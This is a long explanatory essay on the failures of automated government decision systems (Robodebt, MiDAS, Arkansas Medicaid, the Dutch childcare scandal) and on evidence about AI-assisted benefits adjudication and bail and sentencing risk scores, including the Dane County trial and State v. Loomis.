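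The Australian government settled a class action over robodebt for about A$112 million in 2021. Documents that came out at the Royal Commission then supported a new allegation that some officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. People who had repaid an averaged debt can generally choose between a fixed A$1,750 and an individual assessment of their losses. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if the debt materially contributed to the death. About 125,000 people registered, according to SBS. Individually assessed payments are expected to start in mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

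The budget package that contained Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The two settlements will cost the government up to A$660.5 million, and it has also had to refund or cancel the debts.

### How MiDAS turned mismatches into fraud

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) began handling unemployment fraud cases in October 2013. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) recounts that the agency had owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and that an audit had found it might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments. One of the agency's contractors also wanted to change the habits of staff, who were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the consequences were too harsh.

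The process usually started with a mismatch in the data. *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2020) explains that employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency asked them to break the total down by week. When an employer didn't, MiDAS divided the total by 13. Someone who earned $5,000 in the first five weeks of a quarter, then lost the job and drew benefits for the other eight, would appear to have earned about $385 every week, including the eight on benefits.

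MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire. It asked whether the person had intentionally provided false information, and then why they believed they were entitled to benefits, with eight answers to choose from, such as "I needed the money". People who had chosen electronic contact got a generic email that told them to check their online account but did not mention possible fraud. The program examined claims from the previous six years, so many of the people it flagged were no longer on benefits and had little reason to check their accounts.

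If no reply arrived within 10 days online or 14 days by post, the system recorded a finding of intentional fraud. Three of the eight answers, including "I needed the money", produced the same finding even if the person had denied giving false information. Michigan law defines this kind of fraud by intent, which the program had no way to assess.

The claimant next received a demand for the overpayment, a penalty of up to four times that amount, and interest of 1% a month. If the claimant didn't appeal within 30 days, the agency could take their tax refunds and then their wages. Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the people who sued, got a bill for $7,095 in benefits and a penalty of $28,380. An examiner had opened her case after her former employer claimed that she had quit. She did not answer the online questionnaire, which she says she never saw. Because she hadn't replied, the agency found more than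 a year later that she had committed fraud. Her later testimony suggested she may have had some notice of that finding.

Charette reports in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* that the number of people suspected of fraud rose fivefold compared with the old system, and that fraud recoveries and fines increased the agency's funds from about $3 million to more than $69 million in little over a year. He adds that the agency defended MiDAS against internal warnings. The increase in suspected fraud could mean that the software was catching people the staff had missed, as it first appeared, or that it was accusing innocent people. Only a check of the individual cases could distinguish the two.

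### How often MiDAS was wrong

Michigan eventually checked its fraud findings. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) is an early report of the much-quoted figure that 93% of them were wrong. That figure comes from a partial review, in which the state found no fraud in 20,965 of 22,427 cases, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) describes the full review, which covered 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed.

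| Fraud findings reviewed | Number | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First partial review | 22,427 | 93% |
| Full review, computer only | 40,195 | 85% |
| Full review, computer and investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The full review reversed about 44,000 findings. Some people had more than one, and Carr puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000.

These percentages are shares of fraud findings, not of all the claims MiDAS processed. A reversal didn't always mean that the claimant had been entitled to the money. In most of the reversed cases, the agency concluded that the claimant had been overpaid but had not intended fraud. That person might owe the overpayment, but not a penalty of four times that amount. The reviewers also overturned every finding that rested on a missing reply, regardless of what the person had done. The 85% figure is therefore a good measure of how many findings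 lacked support, but not of how many people had made no mistake.

The lower reversal rate for cases with an investigator does not reliably measure what people added either. Those cases may have differed from the start, and staff who made fraud findings used the same decision rules as the software. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives reasons for the first 6,872 reversals in this group. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged wages over the quarter, an error that an employee following the procedure correctly would have repeated.

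It's also unclear how many findings were fully automatic. The agency once estimated only 14.8%, but the final review classed 64% as resolved by computer. The two figures probably reflect different definitions, since a clerk's only part in a case could be recording that no reply had arrived.

Besides the fault with averaging, records described in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* point to a major problem importing data, which meant the system often lacked information it needed when it accused someone.

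Michigan's agency turned off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, within weeks of the start of Robodebt. That November, the US Department of Labor told the state that its practices had broken federal law. Among other things, the department objected that the agency had found intent to defraud without any staff judgement and had based debts on estimated wages.

Compensation took much longer. The State of Michigan (2022) announced a $20 million settlement that covered only people whose money the state had first taken on or after March 9, 2015. A court approved it in January 2024 for about 3,000 people. The state had separately refunded others, but Carr describes claimants who had by then lost homes or gone bankrupt, which refunds could not undo.

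In the 2023 ruling reproduced in FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, a federal appeals court held that two agency supervisors were immune from the claims of the four remaining plaintiffs. All four had received questionnaires and notices with appeal rights, and none had lost benefits that were still being paid, since the state took their money months or years later. The court found that no clearly established law had prohibited the forms, but did not decide whether they were constitutional. A process with several levels of appeal can satisfy a court in four cases and still produce tens of thousands of unsupported findings if most people never appeal.

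### Arkansas and the Netherlands

In Arkansas, the problem was that claimants could not see the code that determined their care. Until 2016, nurses assessed disabled people in a Medicaid programme and used their judgement to set each person's hours of home care. The state then replaced that judgement with a formula that sorted people into tiers based on answers to a long questionnaire, with a fixed number of hours for each tier. Some people with severe disabilities lost more than a third of their care even though their condition had not improved.

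The formula made allocations more consistent, which was one of the state's reasons for using it. But a lawsuit by Legal Aid of Arkansas revealed that the software left out diabetes and handled cerebral palsy incorrectly. Someone with cerebral palsy could confirm that the nurse had entered every answer correctly and still not know why their hours of care were wrong. In 2018 a state judge blocked the system because the state had not given the public proper notice of the new rule.

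The Dutch childcare benefits scandal combined a statistical risk model with very harsh repayment rules. From 2013, the tax administration used the model to choose applications for staff to check, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The model's score did not by itself take away anyone's benefit. The harm came later, because officials and courts read the law as requiring parents to repay a whole year's benefit over a small shortfall or missing document. For example, a mother who had received €10,000 but couldn't prove she had paid the last €300 of her own share of the childcare costs could owe all €10,000.

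Rules like these turn a bias in who gets checked into a bias in who gets punished. Suppose 10% of families in every group make a minor paperwork mistake. If officials check foreign nationals twice as often as citizens, foreign nationals will lose their benefits twice as often. The model was only part of the scandal, because people also started group fraud investigations that put many families under suspicion. The scandal affected tens of thousands of parents, and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

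### Fixed rules and the lessons for AI

Only the Dutch risk model, which learned from past cases, used machine learning, though people often cite all four cases as warnings about AI. Robodebt averaged income by division, MiDAS made its fraud findings with if-then rules that people had written, and the Arkansas formula was also a set of fixed rules.

| System | Kind of software | Main source of the harm |
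|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Fixed calculation | Annual income averaged over fortnights |
| MiDAS | Fixed if-then rules | Silence or a ticked box counted as intent |
| Arkansas home care | Fixed formula | Coding errors and cuts that nobody could explain |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Learned risk model, then staff checks | Selection by nationality, then repayment of the whole benefit |

These failures are therefore weak evidence about how accurately a modern AI system would handle tasks such as reading a payslip or judging a claimant's explanation. A language model might have done better at parts of the job, such as working out from an employer's letter which weeks someone had worked.

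More capable AI would not have fixed the main problem with the data, though. Quarterly earnings of $5,000 could come from five weeks of work or thirteen. A model could estimate which is more likely, and might usually be right, but the agency would still be demanding money based on a guess about a particular person. To find out, someone has to get the weekly records, which employers were often slow to supply when Michigan asked.

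The lessons about delegation carry over much better. Both Robodebt and MiDAS put the burden of proof on people who might never have received the letter or no longer had payslips from years earlier. Both agencies had ample warning, but the errors continued because stopping them meant giving up expected savings or revenue. That incentive would be the same with any kind of software.

Machine learning could also make a fault harder to demonstrate. Anyone can understand Robodebt's averaging error with one division sum, yet the scheme still took more than four years to end. A claimant who suspected that such a model gave too much weight to irregular hours would need access to the model, a large set of other people's cases and probably an expert to prove it.

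### Error and delay without automation

Officials can make bad decisions too. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 44% of denials of SNAP food aid are incorrect and that the US Department of Labor's workers' compensation system has an error rate of 20% to 40%. As of 2017, injured veterans waited an average of five to seven years for a decision on a disability appeal, and an estimated 7% or so died before receiving one. During the pandemic, the share of unemployment benefits paid on time fell from 90% to 52%.

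The SNAP figure comes from a federal measure that also counts procedural mistakes, such as a faulty notice, so some of the people included would not have qualified for food aid anyway. Like the MiDAS figures, it covers only decisions against people. It is still high enough that returning every refusal to an official would not guarantee a fair result.

Michigan also had high error rates in benefits programs outside MiDAS. Michigan Public's *Audit shows high eligibility error rates at state Dept. of Human Services* (2012) reports 2010 error rates of 72% for the state's childcare aid and 77% for its family cash assistance, both higher than two years earlier. These rates alone do not show how many families got the wrong amount, or whether staff or computers caused the errors.

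The unemployment agency's record on appeal was also poor. In the year to September 2016, administrative law judges reversed or modified 41% of all the agency decisions they reviewed. The agency had turned off automatic fraud findings by the start of that year, though some of the decisions may have been older. People who appeal tend to have stronger cases and often bring new facts, so the error rate among all decisions was probably lower. But the figure suggests that turning off the automation did not by itself fix the agency's decisions.

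Automated mistakes can also favour claimants. Charette describes disability-rating software at the US Department of Veterans Affairs that awarded considerably more than a human rater would have approved. Such an error costs taxpayers money, but claimants face a sudden debt only if the government later tries to recover the difference.

### New Zealand's routine renewals and the dispute over sanctions

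New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development automatically re-grants Jobseeker Support when a person meets all the criteria and there are no issues, according to its *About MSD's Automated Decision-Making Standard*. Renewals are much safer to automate because the ministry already has most of the facts, the usual answer is yes, and staff can handle unusual cases. A mistaken renewal can still leave someone with an overpayment to repay, but a correct one prevents a gap in income and saves a caseworker's time. The ministry has not published error rates for these renewals.

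The standard, which the ministry last reviewed in 2026, applies to automated decisions about eligibility, obligations and sanctions. It defines an automated decision as one without "substantial human involvement". Before the ministry automates a decision, it must assess accuracy, reliability, bias and discrimination. It must then monitor the system in proportion to the risk, and review compliance at least every three years.

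Several of the requirements would have helped people in Australia and Michigan. The ministry has to tell the person that a decision was automated, who is accountable for it and how to challenge it. A human must handle the challenge and have the power to correct the decision and to look beyond the facts the system used. With that last power, an official handling a Robodebt claimant's challenge could have questioned the use of income averaging as well as the arithmetic.

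Other parts of the standard are looser. A manager can accept the remaining risk of bias and the legal risk of automating a decision that requires judgement, and the chief executive may approve exceptions to the whole standard. Australian officials more or less accepted legal risk with Robodebt, so the standard's protection depends heavily on who the manager is and whether anyone outside the ministry checks.

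The main dispute is about extending automation from renewing benefits to stopping them. The Ministry of Social Development's *Updating Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Use in MSD Processes* sets out a plan to let computers trigger reviews, request information, confirm a person's rate and, "where appropriate", stop a benefit. The changes were to take effect in stages from March 2026 until September 2027. The ministry promises to automate only simple rules that need no discretion, and to exclude generative AI.

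That promise addresses the Arkansas and Michigan problems only if the rules really are simple. A computer can reliably record a missed appointment. But New Zealand law excuses a missed obligation if the person had a good and sufficient reason, and a hospital stay or a dead phone may not appear in the ministry's data. If the system stops the benefit because nobody replied to a message, it treats silence as the absence of a good reason, much as MiDAS treated it as evidence of fraud. Excluding generative AI doesn't prevent this, since neither Robodebt nor MiDAS used it.

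The ministry makes a fair argument that quick checks prevent small overpayments from growing into large debts. A person who gets a correction after two weeks owes far less than one who gets it after two years. But this argument supports fast requests for information more strongly than it supports automatic stops. The ministry could send the request by computer and have a caseworker call anyone who doesn't answer.

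The plan also removes automation from some applications for hardship help, including food and dental grants. Under the combined changes, staff will review more requests for extra help, while a computer can stop a main benefit. This is close to the opposite of one-sided automation, in which the system may grant a request by itself but only a person may refuse it. The ministry expects the changes to save NZ$157.9 million in operating spending, but it does not separate lower administrative costs from lower benefit payments, and only lower administrative costs would clearly be a gain in efficiency.

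### A trial of AI assistance in Colorado

Magesh and colleagues worked with Colorado's labour department to test a more modest use of AI on unemployment claims from people who had left their jobs. Language models helped officials draft questions to claimants and employers, but did not decide or recommend who should get benefits. For example, if a worker mentions safety concerns and the employer disputes the account, an adjudicator has to ask both sides for details before deciding whether the worker had good cause to quit.

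One model suggested topics to ask about and another drafted the questions, which the adjudicator could edit, delete or add to. Both were small open-weight models that the researchers trained on past claims and ran inside the department's computer system, to protect claimants' data. They were much weaker than the best models of 2026, so the results may understate what current AI could do.

Eight adjudicators worked on 200 past claims. The researchers assigned each claim to four of them, two with the tool and two without, and each adjudicator alternated weekly between working with and without it. This produced 788 drafts. Six senior and quality-assurance staff then compared pairs of questionnaires for the same claim without knowing who or what had written them.

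The tool made little difference overall. Adjudicators who used it were four seconds faster on average, a difference chance could easily produce (p = 0.8), and reviewers had no significant preference for either group's drafts (p = 0.37). The assisted questionnaires were slightly longer (4.3 questions versus 3.8). The tool sped up some easy claims, but on harder ones editing took up the time the adjudicators had saved.

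All eight adjudicators nevertheless rated the tool as useful. Two said it often helped them find new topics, and the reviewers strongly preferred these two adjudicators' assisted drafts to their unaided ones. Their unaided drafts had been worse than their colleagues', but the difference disappeared when they used the tool. This could mean that AI helps weaker adjudicators most and makes an office more consistent. But the finding comes from two people whom the researchers grouped by their survey answers, so it needs a larger trial.

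The adjudicators used a model's draft unchanged only 22% of the time, and reviewers preferred the edited versions to the models' own drafts. Reviewers also compared unedited drafts with the questionnaires the department had originally sent in these cases. In a small sample of 90 comparisons, they preferred the model's draft 54% of the time and the original 31% of the time, and rated the rest as equally good. The paper describes this as a significant improvement, but with p = 0.1, a gap this large would appear about one time in ten even if reviewers had no real preference.

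Adjudicators in the trial who worked without AI also did better than the old questionnaires, winning 56% of comparisons and losing 26%. They may have been more skilled than the department's average adjudicator, or more careful because they knew that someone would evaluate their work. They also had no backlog to clear. If the department had compared the models only with its old files, it could easily have credited AI with an improvement that its own staff achieved when they had enough time.

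## Risk scores in bail and sentencing

The Colorado researchers could ask senior staff which of two questionnaires was better. Nobody can check a bail decision that way, because when a judge jails a defendant until trial, no one finds out what he would have done if released. Some American courts have used risk scores as advice for more than twenty years, and researchers have often compared the scores with judges. Some of the best studies find that most judges predict worse than the score. Others find that following the score would mean harsher decisions than judges make, or that showing judges the score makes no difference to crime.

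### From a criminal record to a recommendation

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is one of the best-known bail scores. According to the Access to Justice Lab's *Dane County PSA DMF RCT Interim Report*, scientists funded by the foundation Arnold Ventures built it from past data on criminal history, new crimes and missed court dates. It uses nine facts about a defendant's age, current charge and record, and leaves out race and gender.

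Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the tool's weights seem to come from logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how much each fact raises the odds of an outcome. The designers apparently rounded the results to whole numbers, so a clerk could add up the score by hand. For example, a fact that doubles the odds of a missed court date might add two points.

The points produce a score from 1 to 6 for missing court, another from 1 to 6 for a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. A second formula, the Decision Making Framework, turns these into a recommendation. In Dane County, Wisconsin, it accounts for state law, local policy and the county's resources, and recommends either cash bail or a signature bond, which releases the defendant without payment. People with identical scores can therefore get different recommendations in different counties.

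*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) describes a similar tool used in a large mid-Atlantic city. The tool gives each defendant between 0 and 30 points for the risk of a new arrest, and the judge sees the total as a score from 1 to 6. It recommends detaining only defendants who score 6, about 16% of them.

### What the accuracy figures mean for one defendant

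Most reviews use AUC to measure how well these tools rank people by risk. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools that found values from 0.64 to 0.73. For sentencing tools, studies of more than 500 people found values from 0.57 to 0.75.

To see what this means for one defendant, suppose 250 of 1,000 released people will have a new arrest, and a court treats the 200 with the highest scores as high risk. If the scores of people with and without a new arrest follow bell curves of equal width, the results would be roughly as follows.

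| AUC | New arrests among the 200 rated high risk | New arrests among the other 800 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (chance) | 50 (25%) | 200 (25%) |
| 0.57 | 64 (32%) | 186 (23%) |
| 0.70 | 93 (46%) | 157 (20%) |
| 0.75 | 106 (53%) | 144 (18%) |

At an AUC of 0.70, a high rating nearly doubles the estimated risk, but a court that jailed all 200 people rated high would jail 107 who would have had no new arrest. It would also fail to jail most of the people who would have had one.

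Better statistics may not improve predictions of reoffending much. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) built their own model for Virginia, which explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending. Their model and the state's still sorted many defendants by risk, which may help a court that has to ration jail beds.

The outcome data are also flawed, because many crimes never lead to an arrest and the number of arrests depends partly on how heavily police patrol an area. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore put more trust in studies that predict missed court dates, which courts record more reliably. They also note that very few studies report calibration, so a judge often cannot know whether a stated 30% risk really means 30%.

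### COMPAS and *State v. Loomis*

In 2016, COMPAS, a commercial tool, became the centre of a dispute about race. The news organisation ProPublica reported that, among people in a Florida county who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk score. The company replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

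A high-risk label can be equally accurate for two groups and still be wrongly applied to a larger share of the people in one group who are not arrested again. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people in one group are arrested again, and 200 of 1,000 in another. A tool labels 500 people in the first group and 200 in the second as high risk, and in each group 70% of those labeled are arrested again. But among the people who are not arrested again, the tool labeled 30% of the first group as high risk (150 of 500) and only 7.5% of the second (60 of 800). Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that no model can satisfy every measure of fairness, except in highly unusual cases such as equal reoffending rates. Judges who predict without a score have the same problem, although nobody publishes their error rates.

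The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two offences involving a car used in a drive-by shooting, but denied taking part in the shooting. His pre-sentence report included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk, and he received six years in prison. He argued that he could not challenge a score whose method was a trade secret, that the score relied on group statistics, and that it took his gender into account.

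The court upheld the sentence and set limits on the use of such scores:

- Judges may consider a score when they think about diverting a low-risk offender from prison, supervising someone in the community, or setting the conditions of probation.
- They may not use it to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is.
- It may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community.
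- They must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

Reports with COMPAS scores must also carry warnings, for example that the method is secret and that researchers in some studies have asked whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.

The limits are less clear than they look, because diverting someone from prison is also a decision about whether he goes to prison. They are also hard to enforce, because an appeal court sees the judge's stated reasons, and a judge can nearly always find some besides the score. The judge who sentenced Loomis said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, which may well be true, but nobody can check it.

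### Two obstacles to comparing judges with scores

Court data can't show whether jailed defendants would have been arrested again if released, a gap researchers call the selective labels problem. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records and scores, and a judge jails 40 of them because of something she noticed at the hearing. Of the 60 she releases, 12 have a new arrest, or 20%. At the same rate, 8 of the 40 she jailed would have had one if released, but if she noticed a real sign of risk, the number might be 20. A researcher who assumed 8 would then conclude that courts could use the score to safely release people whom the judge was right to hold.

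Judges may also have aims other than prediction. A judge who gives a 19-year-old probation may know the defendant is likely to reoffend but think he deserves less punishment than a man of 40. Counting this decision as a failed prediction would be a mistake. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the omitted payoff problem. It is much worse in sentencing than in bail, because judges ordinarily consider retribution and deterrence when they sentence.

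Researchers have two good ways to deal with the missing outcomes. They can study courts that assign cases to judges more or less at random, where the defendants a strict judge jails resemble some that a lenient judge releases. A court can also show judges the score in randomly chosen cases and compare the results with those in the other cases.

### The Dane County trial

Dane County's court commissioners, who run the first hearing after an arrest, saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in a random half of cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Associated Press (2019) reported on one hearing, for a man with three pending misdemeanour cases who had missed a court date. After hearing from his lawyer and the prosecutor, the commissioner called it "a close call", said he would go along with the PSA, and ordered a signature bond.

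*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses 1,891 first-arrest cases, about 40% of those in the trial. An earlier version (2024) breaks them down by the score's recommendation and the commissioner's decision.

| Recommendation and decision | Score hidden (943 cases) | Score shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
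| Both cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Score cash bail, commissioner signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Score signature bond, commissioner cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Total agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The 75.5% agreement rate is weak evidence of deference, because the rate was 69.9% when commissioners did not see the score. Showing it removed 5.6 of about 30 percentage points of disagreement, an acceptance rate of only 19% by the method in *Beyond AI advice*. The commissioners clearly kept effective authority. They also set cash bail about as often as before, in roughly 25% of cases, so the score mostly changed which defendants got it.

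Ben-Michael and colleagues count a decision as wrong if someone given a signature bond misses court or is arrested again, or if someone given cash bail would have done neither on a signature bond. Nobody can observe the second kind of error directly, but random assignment makes it possible to compare how often commissioners make it with and without the score. Suppose each group has 1,000 cases, and 600 people in one group and 580 in the other get a signature bond, attend court and are not arrested again. Because the cases were divided at random, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would attend court and avoid arrest if given a signature bond. The second group must therefore have about 20 more cases of needless cash bail, although nobody can tell which cases they are.

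Error rates with and without the score did not differ significantly for missed court dates, new arrests or new violent arrests, and the estimates were fairly precise.

The score alone did not decide cases for any group of defendants, so the researchers could only calculate a range for how well it would have performed. When commissioners did not see the score, it recommended cash bail for 195 people to whom they gave a signature bond. If a quarter of those people had a new arrest, about the rate in the whole sample, following the score would have imposed needless cash bail on the other 146, or 15.5% of all cases. It would also have spared up to 89 people, or 9.4% of cases, the cash bail that commissioners imposed. Even if none of those 89 would have had a new arrest, needless cash bail would have risen by 6 percentage points.

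The study's actual estimates also show the score producing substantially more unnecessary cash bail. The difference in people wrongly given a signature bond was generally not significant. In the study's 2024 version, the score was clearly worse at predicting new violent arrests when all errors were counted together, and for non-white defendants it was also worse at predicting new arrests of any kind.

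Whether the commissioners or the score is preferable depends on how bad each type of error is. For new arrests, the commissioners do better if needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a wrongly granted signature bond. The threshold is 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent arrests. Below these thresholds the results are inconclusive, and the score did not clearly do better at any value.

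*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the trial's final results. The score influenced decisions. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new arrests, 45% got a signature bond when commissioners saw the score and 58% when they didn't. But 28% of defendants in the group with the score had a new arrest, compared with 27% in the group without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either.

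Griffin and colleagues suggest two explanations. The PSA sorted people poorly in Dane County, where defendants with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. The researchers also estimate that cash bail would change the behavior of only about 5% of defendants.

If so, even a perfect score could have done little, because the decision it informed had little effect on behaviour. This also weakens the trial's measure of accuracy, which counts cash bail as correct for someone who will reoffend, even if he pays it and reoffends anyway. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that they look only at what people would do on a signature bond, because also considering what they would do under cash bail would take stronger assumptions.

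### Studies in which the algorithm does better

The best-known evidence for using algorithms is Kleinberg and colleagues' *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They trained a machine-learning model on bail cases and simulated what would happen if it chose whom to release. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the model could cut crime by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court.

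The judges in that study released people with a 75% predicted risk nearly as often as people with a 48% risk. They seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, so they released high-risk people accused of minor crimes and treated low-risk people accused of serious ones as dangerous. A model trained only to imitate the judges did better than they did, presumably because it kept their general approach without the day-to-day variation.

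Rambachan (2024) used the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges want. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that he estimates at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes about risk. Letting an algorithm make the decisions where judges make such mistakes was an improvement. Letting it make all their decisions was better or worse depending on how one weighs crime against detention.

Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges who already had a risk score, using 37,855 cases from a mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges departed from the tool's recommendation in 18% of cases. They jailed 12% of the people the tool would have released and released 54% of the people it would have jailed.

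A lenient judge will usually release more people who get into trouble, even if she predicts well. To separate skill from leniency, Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who releases 80% of defendants, they ask what would have happened if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. To estimate what would have happened if jailed defendants had been released, they plot each judge's release rate against the share of released defendants who got into trouble, and extend the trend to an imaginary judge who releases everyone.

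By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. At the same release rate, the decisions of the judges who did worse led to a rate of missed court dates and new arrests 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's, an increase of 15%. An estimated 69% of all the judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random, though the standard error is large, at 14 points.

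The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts such as an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They also jailed more low-risk people after hearing the case of another defendant who had been accused of a serious violent crime while out on bail. In a survey, the better judges said they put more weight on mental health, drug problems and money. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges, but experience, politics and a law degree made no clear difference.

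These results depend on the trend line. Without it or some other use of the random assignment, the share of judges who do worse could be anything from 0% to 98%, because of the missing outcomes. A more cautious method that extends the line only as far as the most lenient judge still puts the share at 87% or more.

The estimates imply, though, that the people judges jailed would have gotten into trouble less often than the people they released, which is hard to believe. About 15.9% of released defendants got into trouble, but the trend line predicts only 14.7% if judges released everyone. Since judges released 83% of defendants, the rate among those they jailed would have been only about 9%. This could be true, but the 9% is very sensitive to the 14.7% estimate. If that estimate were two standard errors higher, the rate among jailed people would be about 21%.

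### Sentencing in Virginia and Pennsylvania

Virginia introduced risk scores for some felony sentences in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of prison and jail. Offenders who scored below a cutoff were recommended for an alternative. Stevenson and Doleac compared people just below the cutoff with almost identical people just above it. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The scores therefore affected sentences, but fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative got one.

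Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. The overall incarceration rate for nonviolent offenders did not change, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

One reason was age. Young people reoffend more, so they get higher scores, but judges have long been more lenient with them because they consider them less to blame. With the scores in use, defendants under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated relative to older ones, and their sentences rose 12% relative to those of older defendants. In a simulation in which judges followed every recommendation, these increases were 15 points and 53%. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) find that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened young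 people's sentences. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that reoffending would have been slightly higher, but this part of the simulation assumes that people in prison would have behaved like released people with the same score, so the selective labels problem remains.

Statewide, the effect of the scores did not clearly differ by race, but the gap between black and white defendants grew in the courts that responded most to the scores. Judges in those courts were more likely to use their discretion to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with black defendants who had the same score.

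A score can also be useful to a judge for reasons unrelated to prediction. Virginia judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends harms a judge more than locking up someone who wouldn't have, and a low score gives the judge some protection from blame. Albright's findings on judges' incentives in Kentucky are consistent with this.

Judges in Pennsylvania mostly ignored the state's risk score for sentencing. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 judges and other officials about the tool, which the state introduced in July 2020. It adds up points for facts such as age, gender and past convictions to give a total between 0 and 18. A defendant under 21 gets 5 points for age, and one over 49 gets none. After years of public criticism, the state's sentencing commission hid the score and its category from judges. If the score is low or high, judges see only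 "Additional Information", which means they should consider ordering a report on the defendant's background. Otherwise they see "NA".

Judges called the tool "useless" and "a waste of time", and the commission found in an early analysis that it had no effect on sentencing. Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached agreed to talk, and she suspects they knew more about such tools than most judges do. But her explanation is convincing. Counties already had their own habits about when to order reports, and judges could make little use of a message that left out whether the risk was high or low. This example is therefore weak evidence about how judges would treat a clear and accurate score.

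### Why the studies can all be right

The studies tested different tools on different questions.

| Study | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dane County trial | Commissioners with and without the PSA | No gain in accuracy |
| Dane County trial | The PSA's own recommendation and commissioners | More needless cash bail under the PSA |
| Kleinberg and colleagues | A machine-learning model and judges | Large simulated gains |
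| Angelova and colleagues | A local score and judges who had seen it, at equal release rates | 90% of judges worse, 10% better |
| Stevenson and Doleac | Sentencing before and after risk scores | No robust fall in reoffending |

The threshold explains much of the apparent conflict between Dane County and the mid-Atlantic city. The PSA recommended cash bail for about 36% of defendants, while commissioners imposed it on about 25%. A score that recommends cash bail for many more people will usually recommend it for more people who don't need it, even if it ranks defendants well. Angelova and colleagues removed this difference by comparing everyone at the same release rate. If Ben-Michael and colleagues had moved the cutoff so that the PSA also recommended cash bail for 25%, the PSA would have looked less harsh. It is unclear whether it would have beaten the commissioners, because it ranked defendants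 in Dane County poorly.

The mid-Atlantic tool was also better suited to its setting. The city developed it from local cases and updated it several times, and it predicted nearly as well as a more sophisticated machine-learning model.

Judges in the two places also had different information. In the mid-Atlantic city, they usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video, typically lasted less than five minutes, and almost never included a prosecutor. In the Dane County hearing that the Associated Press described, lawyers for both sides argued in front of the commissioner. People who work from mostly the same information as the algorithm have fewer chances to add something useful, so the poor results in the mid-Atlantic city may not apply to fuller hearings.

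Finally, a score can predict better than judges and still fail to improve their decisions when used as advice. Judges may follow it in easy cases, where they would have made the same decision anyway, and reject it in the cases where it would have helped. They may also be pursuing another goal, as in Virginia. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that reluctance to jail young people affects bail too, which would mean that Kleinberg and colleagues overestimated the judges' mistakes. Angelova and colleagues tested this by analyzing age groups separately and found similar results in each, so sympathy for the young does not seem to explain the judges' poor performance, at least in the city they studied.

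### Whether bad overrides justify a binding score

The finding that 90% of judges do worse than the algorithm is based on each judge's decisions as a whole. It does not show that most overrides are mistakes, so it does not establish that the score should decide. The figures that Angelova and colleagues report imply that about 29% of the people released against a recommendation to detain went on to miss court or have a new arrest, about twice the rate for people the tool would have released. The other 71% did neither, and the override spared them jail without harming the public.

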